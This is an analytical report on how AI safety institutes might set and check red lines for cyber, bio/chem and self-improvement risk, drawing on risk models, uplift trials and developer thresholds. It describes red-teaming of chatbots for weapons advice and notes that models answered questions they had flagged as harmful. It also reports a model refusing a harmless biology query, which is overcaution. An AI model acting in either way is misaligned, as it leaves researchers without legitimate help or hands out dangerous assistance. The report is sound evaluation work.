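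$$p_{\max}=\frac{250}{50\times 4\times 20}=0.0625$$

AI can therefore be allowed to raise the success rate from 5 per cent to at most 6.25 per cent. Nobody can measure the rate for real crimes before a model's release, so the last step is to connect it to a test score. Suppose experts judge that the real success rate rises in a straight line, from 5 per cent with a model that never completes a certain cyber range to 10 per cent with one that always does. The tolerated rate of 6.25 per cent is a quarter of the way from 5 to 10, so the capability threshold is a 25 per cent completion rate on the range, which an institute can test.

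The threshold depends as much on the other assumptions as on the tolerated loss. If experts thought that a perfect range score would raise the success rate of real attacks only to 7.5 per cent, the threshold would be 50 per cent. If each successful attack did $25 million of damage, the highest tolerable success rate would be 5 per cent, and any help from AI would push losses above the tolerated level. The damage figure comes from insurers, victims and police, so an institute could test the model perfectly and still use the wrong threshold.

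### A common floor, and how well it holds up

Anterola and colleagues tried this kind of calculation with real data. They propose expected annual harm as the common measure, so that red lines about capability and red lines about harm can be compared in dollars. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They treat the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound. They then divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack, from phishing to national-scale sabotage, and estimate how many extra attacks AI would lead to and how many of those would succeed.

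For ransomware against large companies, for example, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI and 5,000 more with it. They assume that 60 per cent of the extra attempts succeed, a figure taken from the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint's range score. At $4 million per success, the extra harm is $12 billion a year. The total for all ten kinds of attack is $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use a model like Mythos Preview through a public interface. Varying the baseline across its interval gives a total of between $13.6 billion and $135.8 billion.

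The range score hardly changes these totals. With GPT-5.5's score the estimate is $55.9 billion, and with no complete runs it is still about $49.9 billion. Nearly three quarters of the headline figure comes from phishing, email fraud, common malware and ransomware against small firms, and the estimates for those do not use the range score. All three totals are roughly 50 or more times the paper's reference level for intolerable harm, $1 billion a year. If the dollar calculation set the threshold, a model could cross it without completing the range once.

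Anterola and colleagues instead propose that enhanced safeguards should start when a model's rate of complete takeovers on The Last Ones is distinguishable from zero, with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens and a number of runs chosen in advance. They acknowledge that this floor rests on the observed change from no takeovers to some, and would stand even if the dollar figures changed. The floor is easy to check, and both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have crossed it. But they don't use the common measure of harm to set the common threshold, so the central question remains open.

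One lucky run can trigger the rule, although the rule is designed to prevent this. It requires the lower limit of an exact confidence interval to be above zero, and a single success always meets that requirement, since even one success in ten runs gives a lower limit of 0.25 per cent. In practice the rule is "at least one takeover", which is easier to meet with more runs. A model with a true success rate of 1 per cent would trigger it about 10 per cent of the time in ten runs and 63 per cent of the time in a hundred. Requiring the lower limit to exceed 5 per cent would guard against luck, but GPT-5.5's 2 successes in 10 runs would then fall short.

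Changes to several inputs could also shift the dollar estimate substantially. The split among the ten kinds of attack is not independent evidence, because the figures were chosen to add up to $500 billion. Multiplying estimates for each step of an attack on a large network gives a success rate of 8.4 per cent instead of 60 per cent. The calculation also applies AI's higher success rates only to the extra attacks. If existing attackers below the level of elite and state groups improved to the same rates, the total would rise by another $96.5 billion. The calculation also leaves out AI's help to defenders, which could lower the total. By the paper's estimate, $18.25 billion would remain even if defensive AI cancelled all the extra harm from the common attacks.

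Their treatment of access is more useful to an institute. They multiply the harm from public access by an exposure factor, which is 2 for open weights (model files that anyone can download) and between 0.001 and 0.09 for vetted customers, depending on the attacker's skill. To reduce the harm from $67.9 billion to $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of public access. Their estimate for vetted access is below that, at $0.32 billion, but it relies on guessed exposure factors. Measuring the real ones would require audits of how often identity checks admit the wrong customer and how often users get round the safeguards. The $1 billion figure is also only a rough comparison, because it comes from SB 53 and applies to single incidents, while the estimates are annual totals.

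### Building a risk model from attack steps

Anterola and colleagues borrowed their method from SaferAI, a research organisation that has put more work into estimating the inputs. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models, each for one kind of attack. They chose the nine by combining types of attacker, target and method, then discarding any that were unrealistic, near-duplicates or unlikely to gain from AI. The models range from amateurs sending phishing emails to a leading state's spies stealing secrets. Two pairs of models differ only in the size of the target, to show whether AI lets the same attackers take on bigger victims.

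Each model has the four factors of the worked example: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success. SaferAI breaks the chance of success into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network or moving between its machines. The modellers include a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack. The expected annual loss is then

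$$L=N_{\text{attackers}}\times N_{\text{attempts}}\times \prod_{i} P(s_i\mid s_{i-1},B)\times D$$

where *D* is the damage per success, *s~i~* is success at step *i*, and *B* is the hardest benchmark task that the AI model can solve. Each step's probability assumes that the attacker has completed the step before. If a step offers two independent methods and the attacker can try both, the chance that at least one works is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B).

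Small gains at each step of an attack can greatly raise its overall chance of success, because the steps' probabilities are multiplied together. Anterola and colleagues took seven probabilities from SaferAI's ransomware model: 0.60 for getting in, then 0.50, 0.70, 0.65, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 for the later steps. They multiply to about 8.4 per cent. If AI raised each one by a tenth of its value, no single step would look very different, but the chance of completing the attack would nearly double, to 16 per cent. A tester looking for a large jump in one skill could miss this.

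The modellers first estimate all the factors for a world where attackers get no real help from AI, using incident data, case studies and a specialist's review. They then translate scores on two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities), into changes in those factors. For each factor, an expert sees five tasks of increasing difficulty and, for each task, estimates the factor's value if attackers had an AI model that could solve tasks up to that difficulty. The experts need not repeat the exercise for every new model, because a tester can look up the model's score.

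For the scenario of ransomware against small firms, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and answered again. Ten factors and five tasks required 50 estimates from each expert per round, or about 900 from the whole panel over two rounds. Because this process is slow and expensive, SaferAI also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts and used its answers for the results across all nine scenarios.

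Monte Carlo simulation combines the answers. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values to get one possible annual loss. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of losses. All the values in each repetition come from the same expert because someone who expects many more attackers may also expect them to succeed more often, and mixing experts would lose that connection.

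### What SaferAI's models found

AI as of October 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios compared with no AI, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. An AI able to solve the hardest tasks in both benchmarks would raise the estimates further. No single factor explained the increases in every scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. Murray and colleagues call the figures illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

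The uncertainty is large even in the one scenario where human experts made the estimates. The human panel's estimate of how much AI multiplied the total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The two groups agreed well on the chances of success at each step, within 6 per cent on average and never more than 15 per cent apart. They disagreed about quantities such as the number of attackers, for which the simulated experts' figures were up to 70 per cent lower. In the simulation using the humans' estimates, the average loss was also higher than the middle half of the losses, which happens when a few very large possible losses raise the average so much.

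In the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large firms, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts reasoned that the tools of 2025 would get in the way of skilled attackers or mislead them. That is possible, but Murray and colleagues trace part of the decline to the shape of the estimates. Their formula for the average of a quantity with lowest value *a*, most likely value *m* and highest value *b* is

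$$\mu=\frac{a+4m+b}{6}$$

In an invented example, the estimate without AI runs from 1 to 21 with a most likely value of 2, so its average is 5. If a simulated expert keeps the same most likely value but narrows the range to between 1 and 3, the average falls to 2, and the risk seems to have dropped by more than half. The two declines are therefore weak evidence that AI hinders skilled attackers.

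The risk models have also become outdated quickly. SaferAI put the state of the art at 55 per cent of Cybench, but by July 2026 Anterola and colleagues had excluded that benchmark because leading AI models solved about 93 per cent of it. Once AI models can solve nearly all of a benchmark, a stronger model scores almost the same as a weaker one, so the estimated risk stops rising even if the real risk continues to rise. SaferAI would then need new tasks and would have to consult experts again.

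### Bayesian networks as threshold monitors

The Berkeley paper proposes a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain facts and the probabilities that connect them. Each fact is a node with a set of possible states, so the quality of malicious code written by an AI model might be "novice" or "expert". An arrow from one node to another means that the state of the first changes the probabilities of the second. Modellers choose the nodes by breaking a published threshold into parts, such as the attacker's skill or the ability to find zero-days, until they can estimate each part. SaferAI's models are simple networks too, but they calculate the loss from one chosen kind of attack. The Berkeley design is meant to track how close a system is to a threshold as different kinds of evidence arrive, and it can include defences as nodes.

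A small invented network, using the earlier figures, shows how the updating works. Attempts have already doubled, so there are 200 a year. If the AI model can write expert-level attack code, 10 per cent of attacks succeed and expected harm is $400 million. If it cannot, 5 per cent succeed and expected harm is $200 million. Before testing, experts give the model a 20 per cent chance of having the ability, so the expected harm is

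$$0.2\times 400+0.8\times 200=240$$

million dollars, just below the tolerated 250. An institute then runs a test that a capable model passes 80 per cent of the time and an incapable one passes 10 per cent of the time, perhaps by luck. If the model passes, the probability that it has the ability becomes

$$\frac{0.2\times 0.8}{0.2\times 0.8+0.8\times 0.1}=\frac{2}{3}$$

and expected harm rises to about $333 million, over the limit. If it fails, the probability drops to about 5 per cent and expected harm to about $211 million.

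A government could define "tolerated risk" in different ways. It could limit the average, which would make the untested model in this example acceptable at $240 million. Or it could require less than a 10 per cent chance that the true figure is above $250 million. The untested model breaks that rule because it has a 20 per cent chance of being the dangerous kind, and it would comply only after failing the test. The second rule puts the burden of testing on the developer, as the Beijing scientists wanted.

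Real networks need far more probabilities. A two-state node with five two-state parents needs them for 32 combinations of parent states, and one with ten such parents needs them for 1,024. Experts can supply starting values, and modellers can weight each opinion as if it were a certain number of real observations, so that field data gradually outweigh it. A standard network also has no loops. It can represent attackers defeating a defence, but to show defenders responding and attackers adapting in turn, modellers must add separate nodes for each period. Jackson and colleagues therefore expect early networks to be small or medium-sized and to answer narrow questions.

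### Can such estimates support a red line?

The most common objection is that these models turn guesses into precise-looking figures. If a model multiplies four estimates and each is double the true value, the result is 16 times too high. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried that adding detail would create a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. Murray and colleagues reply that publishing numbers lets critics find the exact assumption they reject, which they can't do with a phrase like "meaningful uplift". This is a good reason to build models, but a weaker reason to penalise a developer based on a model's output.

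Expert disagreement matters most close to a limit. Suppose eight experts put the annual harm at $100 million and a ninth puts it at $2 billion. The average is about $311 million, above the $250 million limit, though eight of the nine think the risk is well below it. The median is $100 million, which is under the limit. A government that uses such a model should therefore choose the rule for combining estimates before it sees them. SaferAI's own panel also gives some reason for caution, because one expert estimated a value with AI at a third of the value without it, apparently ignoring the starting figure.

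Nobody can check a model of catastrophe against past catastrophes of the same kind, because none have happened. Even for ordinary cybercrime, damage figures differ widely between sources, and databases of vulnerabilities rarely record whether an attacker used AI. The workshop paper suggests testing parts of a model instead. A randomised trial could measure how much AI helps novice hackers with one step, and modellers could compare the result with the experts' estimate. They can also vary each input to find which assumptions most affect the model's output and are therefore most worth checking, though a model whose output barely changes may still be wrong.

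Critics also object that the models assume defenders and law enforcement don't respond to changes in attacks. In the worked example, twice as many attacks might lead to more arrests, which would deter some groups, or firms might buy better protection. Easy profits could also attract new groups, which would increase attacks further. SaferAI's estimates account for such responses slightly, since its simulated experts cited the risk of detection by police as a reason attackers would not make many more attempts. Modellers can add defensive responses or update the model often, but each added response requires more uncertain estimates.

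Some of the remaining biases overstate risk and others understate it. SaferAI assumes that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, which overstates the risk from a well-guarded model. It also covers only nine scenarios, so its total leaves out every other kind of attack. Some workshop participants suspected that many current methods therefore give something like a lower bound on risk. A lower bound is good enough for deciding which defence to improve first, and different models may agree on that ranking even if their dollar figures differ. But a safety limit needs a cautious upper estimate, which none of these models yet provides.

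### Who could maintain the models

The EU's code of practice already calls for "state of the art" risk modelling from developers of the most advanced models but doesn't define the term, so someone has to decide what is good enough. Some workshop participants wanted developers to build the basic risk models, since they know their systems best, and outside evaluators to challenge and extend those models with independent information. The participants also warned against letting one organisation advise a developer and later audit it. For a view across many models, they considered a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which combines the work of separate research groups. They noted that governments have pressed that panel to be conservative, and that an AI version would also face commercial pressure.

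An institute such as AISI could take the evaluator's role, but besides people who can run cyber ranges, it would need specialists who understand both real attacks and how AI changes them. Workshop participants found this combination scarce. The institute would also need statisticians to build and stress-test the models, and trained facilitators to question experts without leading them. Threat analysts would have to keep a list of every assumption, with the evidence for it, and revisit the model when a stronger AI or a new kind of attack makes an assumption doubtful. Participants preferred this to reviewing the model on a fixed schedule.

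An institute can measure a model's score on its own cyber range, but it can't turn that score into a risk estimate using only evidence it gathered itself. Developers hold the logs that show how criminals use their models and how often safeguards fail, while victims and insurers know what attacks cost. Workshop participants suggested legal protection for organisations that report problems in good faith, and a neutral body to collect the reports, modelled on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation. They also suggested sharing the most detailed scenarios only with trusted technical bodies, since a full account of the easiest route to a damaging attack would also help attackers.

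## Testing for help with biological and chemical weapons

AISI can find out whether a model can take over a company network by telling it to try. Nobody can test the red lines on biological and chemical weapons this way, because the direct experiment would give some people a model, withhold it from others, and see who made a working weapon. That would be illegal in most countries, and a success could kill people. Testers therefore have to measure something safer and infer the danger from it. As Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out, they also have no real AI-enabled attacks to check that inference against, which is partly why informed people still disagree about the risk.

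### From written questions to laboratory work

The easiest substitute to run is a written test. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* compares scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments from the non-profit SecureBio. Three dozen leading experts averaged 22 per cent on the portions they took. Recent models scored between 55 and 61 per cent on their own, but novices who used models scored only 28 per cent. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, is the source of the novices' figure. It found that novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Despite this large uplift, the novices did worse than the models would have done alone, so a model's own score is a poor guide to how much it helps a particular person.

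In expert red-teaming, a specialist plays the attacker in a conversation with the model, instead of asking fixed questions, and judges the answers. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises several such testers' experiences. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said that one chatbot answered questions he hadn't thought to ask, and he found its cunning chilling. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real harm. Relman's session can't settle this disagreement because it had no comparison group. An expert can judge whether an answer is accurate, but not whether a novice would have asked for it, found it elsewhere or managed to use it.

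In planning tasks, participants write a plan with or without a model, and specialists grade the plans without knowing who had which. A RAND trial published in 2024 found no significant difference between the two groups' plans. Someone who has never worked in a laboratory may still fail to carry out a good plan, so the closest substitute for testing the dangerous task itself is to have people do laboratory work that resembles part of it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier public trials of this kind had ten participants or fewer, and describes a much larger one.

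### A randomised trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues work mainly at Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. The 77 people in one group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants were given goals but no instructions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them, and the researchers had registered the main outcome in advance.

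That outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with models completed them (5.2 per cent), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6 per cent). The P value was 0.759, which means that if models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about three times in four. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate with only the internet, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

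The other measures were somewhat more favourable to the models. In the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger and statistically significant, but this was one of several comparisons, and dropping the people who left can upset the balance that random assignment creates. The model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

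To use more of the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model after seeing the results. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5 per cent probability that the effect is positive. If the uncertainty is roughly lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), there is about a 13 per cent chance that access at least doubles the success rate. A government that considered a doubling intolerable, and required its probability to be below 10 per cent, could not clear even these models on this evidence.

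Several features of the trial could make the models look less useful than they are. Two in five members of the model group never uploaded an image for analysis, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told the press that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A more experienced user might have caught some of these errors. However, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so someone who completed all of them might still be unable to do the whole job alone.

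The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, was one of the trial's two funders. Each funder had a representative on the advisory board. The researchers consulted the funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over it.

### How many people a trial needs

The trial's main weakness is its size, which the researchers based on a reasonable but wrong forecast. They expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group to complete the core tasks. About 75 people in each group would have given them a 90 per cent chance of detecting that difference. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected, and so few people in either group succeeded that even a large relative effect would have been hard to detect.

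Suppose a model really doubles the success rate, from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting this with an ordinary two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the number of people needed in each group is

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[0.066\times0.934+0.132\times0.868]}{(0.132-0.066)^2}\approx 320$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent level and the 0.84 to the 80 per cent chance. The one-sided test that Hong and colleagues used would need about 250. They had 76 and 77, and they calculated that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which here means a rise from 6.6 to 12.4 per cent.

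The same formula gives the numbers for other effects:

| Success without a model | Success with a model | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 18.8% | 40.4% (what the researchers expected) | about 70 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% (a doubling) | about 320 |
| 6.6% | 9.2% (1.4 times) | about 1,640 |
| 20% | 40% (a doubling on an easier task) | about 80 |

An institute could save a lot of money by choosing tasks that about a fifth of unaided novices complete. But easier tasks are usually further from making a weapon, so the institute would be measuring something less relevant more precisely. Counting intermediate steps, as Hong and colleagues did, has a similar drawback, because participants can complete more steps and still fail the task.

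### Trials take longer than model releases

Two of the developers released new models during the eight weeks, and participants got access to GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August. The paper appeared on 18 February 2026, six months after the last session. A trial with 320 people in each group would need more than four rounds of the same size, or about eight months in one laboratory. The researchers would have to choose between using an outdated model throughout and mixing the results of several models. In September 2026, Anthropic published system cards for two new releases three weeks apart.

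Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models. The closest work is a reanalysis of the 2025 trial by SecureBio and RAND, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). It examined a computer-based step in which participants chose materials and a method for one of the core tasks. Participants' notebooks showed that only 29 people in the model group had used the right materials with the right method. The original analysis had counted 56 as having requested the right materials, but many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could be as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29) rather than 21 per cent (12 of 56). The lower figure had suggested that clumsy laboratory work was the main obstacle.

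The 29 may have been more able than the rest, so the others would not necessarily have done as well with better advice. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and respond better to badly written prompts, and they infer that a new trial could find a larger uplift. This seems plausible, so the 2025 result is weak reassurance about current models. Other SecureBio scientists, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so a novice's inexperience is a poor safeguard. The low completion rates in both groups are some evidence against this, at least for people working alone for eight weeks.

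### DualChem and the case for secret questions

The US centre, CAISSI, has helped build a written test for chemistry. It signed a research agreement with Scale AI in February 2025, and the first benchmark produced under that agreement, DualChem, came out in October 2026. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that chemists wrote 600 questions that could serve either legitimate research or harm, and that reviewers with doctoral-level expertise checked them. Government specialists informed the scope and the categories of question. Scale then tested more than 30 models, which answered about 50 per cent of the questions correctly on average, with the best reaching about 67 per cent.

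Scale also measured uplift. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32 per cent without a model and about 48 per cent with one. Their scores for answering questions rose by about half, but the 2025 trial is a good reason not to assume that this gain carries over to the laboratory. Because the participants had chemistry degrees, the result is more relevant to a threshold about people with some technical training than to one about the general public.

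Models tested on DualChem often identified that a question could serve a harmful purpose and then answered it anyway. Sehwag had expected refusals to become more common as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but found no such pattern. Answering may not have been wrong, though, since every question also has a legitimate use. These results show that the models' risk assessments differ from experts', but not that a model has crossed a red line.

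Scale keeps the questions private. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale explains that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning that they do well on those questions without being equally good at others. If a model can really answer half of such questions but has memorised the answers to 100 of the 600, it will get about 350 right and score 58 per cent. A regulator with a threshold at 55 per cent would then raise a false alarm. A developer could also train a model to refuse published questions while leaving the underlying ability intact, which would make the score too low. But keeping the questions private prevents outside scientists from checking whether they are any good. A chemistry score is also weak evidence of a model's ability in biology, although companies' thresholds often combine the two. A discussion under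 *It's time we took chem out of chem bio* points out that a pathogen can spread from person to person, while the harm from most chemicals is limited by the amount that someone makes and releases.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic decided

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it treated the model as "High" in biological and chemical capability and added safeguards. It said at the time that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, according to Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots into coughing up bioweapon*. The GPT-5.6 models have the same rating. OpenAI publishes scores on written biology tests in its system cards, but it based the rating on a judgement that those scores leave too much doubt. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic and Google took similar precautions in 2025, when they too could no longer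 rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, explains the company's two thresholds for these weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

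Three weeks later it reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model gives two main reasons for the CB-2 finding: Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 on the tests, and it still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. These reasons are easier to examine than a rating alone, but they make the new finding depend on the old one. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi describes Anthropic using the same approach for an earlier model and calls it sensible, though he notes that Opus 5 was marginally better than Mythos 5 at virology. The Berkeley paper on cyber thresholds criticised this kind of comparison because small increases add up. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the year's changes.

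Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the outside evaluators that tested the model before release. But the system card's summary cites external findings only on automated AI research, not on the CB-2 decision. Anthropic wrote the CB-2 threshold and decided that its own model was below it.

### What an institute would need to check CB-2

An institute has little reason to dispute the CB-1 finding, because Anthropic has already accepted the less convenient answer. The CB-2 finding matters more, because if it is wrong, a more dangerous model would have safeguards meant for a less dangerous one. A direct test would compare a team that includes one of the rare specialists with a similar team that has the model instead, to see whether the team with the model does as well on a safe substitute for weapons work.

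The institute would need a version of the model without safeguards, and specialists with security clearance to judge the results. It would also need classified information about which actors are seeking such weapons and where they get stuck, because a model replaces scarce expertise only if it supplies what those actors lack. Governments can provide the specialists and the information more easily than a company can. But they could not publish much of the reasoning, so the public would have to trust the institute's judgment instead of the developer's.

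Rare experts are hard to recruit in large numbers. A trial with 15 participants in each group would reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise in the success rate from 20 to roughly 65 per cent. Grading participants' work in detail would provide more information than counting successes, but an institute would probably still have to rely on expert judgement for much of its conclusion.

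Finally, an institute would need a laboratory. AISI reported in December 2025 that leading models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria, but that finding covers only what the models wrote. The UK has since set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, which could let the government test what people do with such protocols. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* puts the lab's funding at £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the companies provide the full amount, two thirds of the money will come from developers whose models the lab may have to judge. The lab could still work independently, but only if the companies have no say over which tests it runs or what it publishes.

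### Acting without proof

Precautionary classification avoids most of these difficulties because the developer does not have to prove that a model is dangerous. OpenAI only had to admit that it could not rule out GPT-5 helping a novice make a weapon. This is a sensible default when the harm could be enormous and a conclusive trial would take longer than the time between releases.

Refusing questions that could help someone make a weapon also hinders researchers, because the same knowledge helps others make vaccines. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes asking several leading models about preparing clinical samples. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while all the others answered. A molecular biologist gave the best open-weight answers 85 per cent and Opus 5's answer 75 per cent. The comparison used only one question and one judge,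 and Anthropic's own tests found that Opus 5.5 rarely refused harmless requests. But if a freely available model answers just as well, the refusal inconveniences a scientist without keeping the information from anyone else.

Much of this burden seems to come from imprecise filters. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work such as virology. Anthropic continues to treat its newer models as having reached CB-1, so a developer can evidently keep a cautious rating while making it much less burdensome.

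A more fundamental complaint is that "we cannot rule it out" is unfalsifiable, because no test can prove that a model will never help anyone. A developer could therefore keep the rating forever, or drop it when a competitor does, without contradicting any evidence. Developers could fix this by stating in advance what result would lead them to remove the rating. For example, one might promise to remove it if a trial showed, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model makes novices less than twice as likely to succeed.

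Such a promise would make the rating testable, but the test would be expensive. With the success rates of the 2025 trial, a new trial would need about 365 people in each group to give a model that provided no help an 80 per cent chance of passing. If the true uplift were 1.4 times, still well below the limit, it would need nearly 1,200. An easier task would reduce these numbers but would be less closely linked to the danger. Until someone pays for a trial on that scale, an institute can do more good by trying to get round the safeguards that the rating requires, to check whether they work.

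## Testing for automated AI research

An institute can stage a cyberattack or a laboratory trial itself, but it can't stage automated AI research in the same way. The danger is a change in how fast a company develops its models, and most of the evidence for that stays inside the company. Developers call the goal recursive self-improvement, which Fortune (2026) describes as using AI models to design and build more capable successors with little human help. Some researchers hope such systems would discover how to make AI safe, but many safety experts fear that other abilities would improve faster.

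### Five ways to draw the line

The Beijing scientists wanted no system to be able to improve itself without human approval. Developers have mostly set thresholds for the speed of AI progress instead. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the levels High and Critical here too, and a model can reach Critical in two ways. Anthropic has replaced its original definition with a second one.

| Line | What crosses it | What only the company can observe |
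|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | An effect like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | How much more its researchers get done |
| OpenAI, Critical (early sign) | A superhuman research-scientist agent | What its unreleased agents achieve |
| OpenAI, Critical (late sign) | A generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | When it began and finished each internal model |
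| Anthropic, earlier | Two average years of growth in effective training compute within one year | Computing power used and gains from better algorithms |
| Anthropic, present | A sustained doubling of the pace of progress | The pace with AI, and an estimate of the pace without it |

OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generational improvement. Its framework says that a fivefold speed-up would cut such a step to four weeks, which implies that OpenAI thinks one took about 20 weeks in 2024.

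Effective training compute, the quantity in Anthropic's earlier definition, combines raw computing power with better algorithms. If a company uses five times as much computing power and its algorithms become seven times as efficient, effective compute rises 35-fold. Anthropic estimated that this was the average yearly growth between early 2018 and early 2024. Two such years in one would mean growth of

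$$35^2=1{,}225$$

which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. The definition referred to the world's most capable model, so if a competitor had the best model, Anthropic would have needed the competitor's figures as well as its own.

Anthropic has replaced that definition with the twofold test. OpenAI's thresholds date from April 2025 and still seem to be in force. OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach in May, and applied its cyber threshold in *Path to Astra* in September. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite the framework. That same month, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to extend it across training and deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes new safety cases and a review before each stage.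 OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a new self-improvement threshold.

A company that worked at three times its former pace for a year would cross Anthropic's line and could stay below OpenAI's late sign. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique from May 2026, objects that a fivefold speed-up allows about three years' worth of progress before the threshold applies. That figure depends on the length of "several months", which OpenAI doesn't define. Three months at five times the former pace would produce 15 months' worth of progress, and seven months would produce nearly three years' worth. The early sign could apply sooner, but OpenAI would have to decide what counts as superhuman.

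The critique also points out that OpenAI has no way to measure whether two steps between models are equally large. An outsider can't use public release dates instead, because companies hold models back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Progress would look slow from outside while a company kept its best models for its own research, then fast if it released several at once.

Even the right dates wouldn't show what caused a speed-up. A company that buys twice as many chips or hires more researchers may move faster without any help from AI. To attribute the gain to AI, a tester has to estimate how fast the company would have moved without AI, which nobody can observe directly.

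### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

Outsiders have therefore relied mainly on a test of the models themselves, METR's time horizon. It works like AISI's time horizon for cyber tasks, but uses a success rate of 50 per cent instead of 80. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that it does not measure how long the model can run. METR's tasks are mostly software work, which is a large part of AI research.

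When models' time horizons were short, METR could use them to help judge risk. It estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes, and considered the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessor. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol but could not get a robust number.

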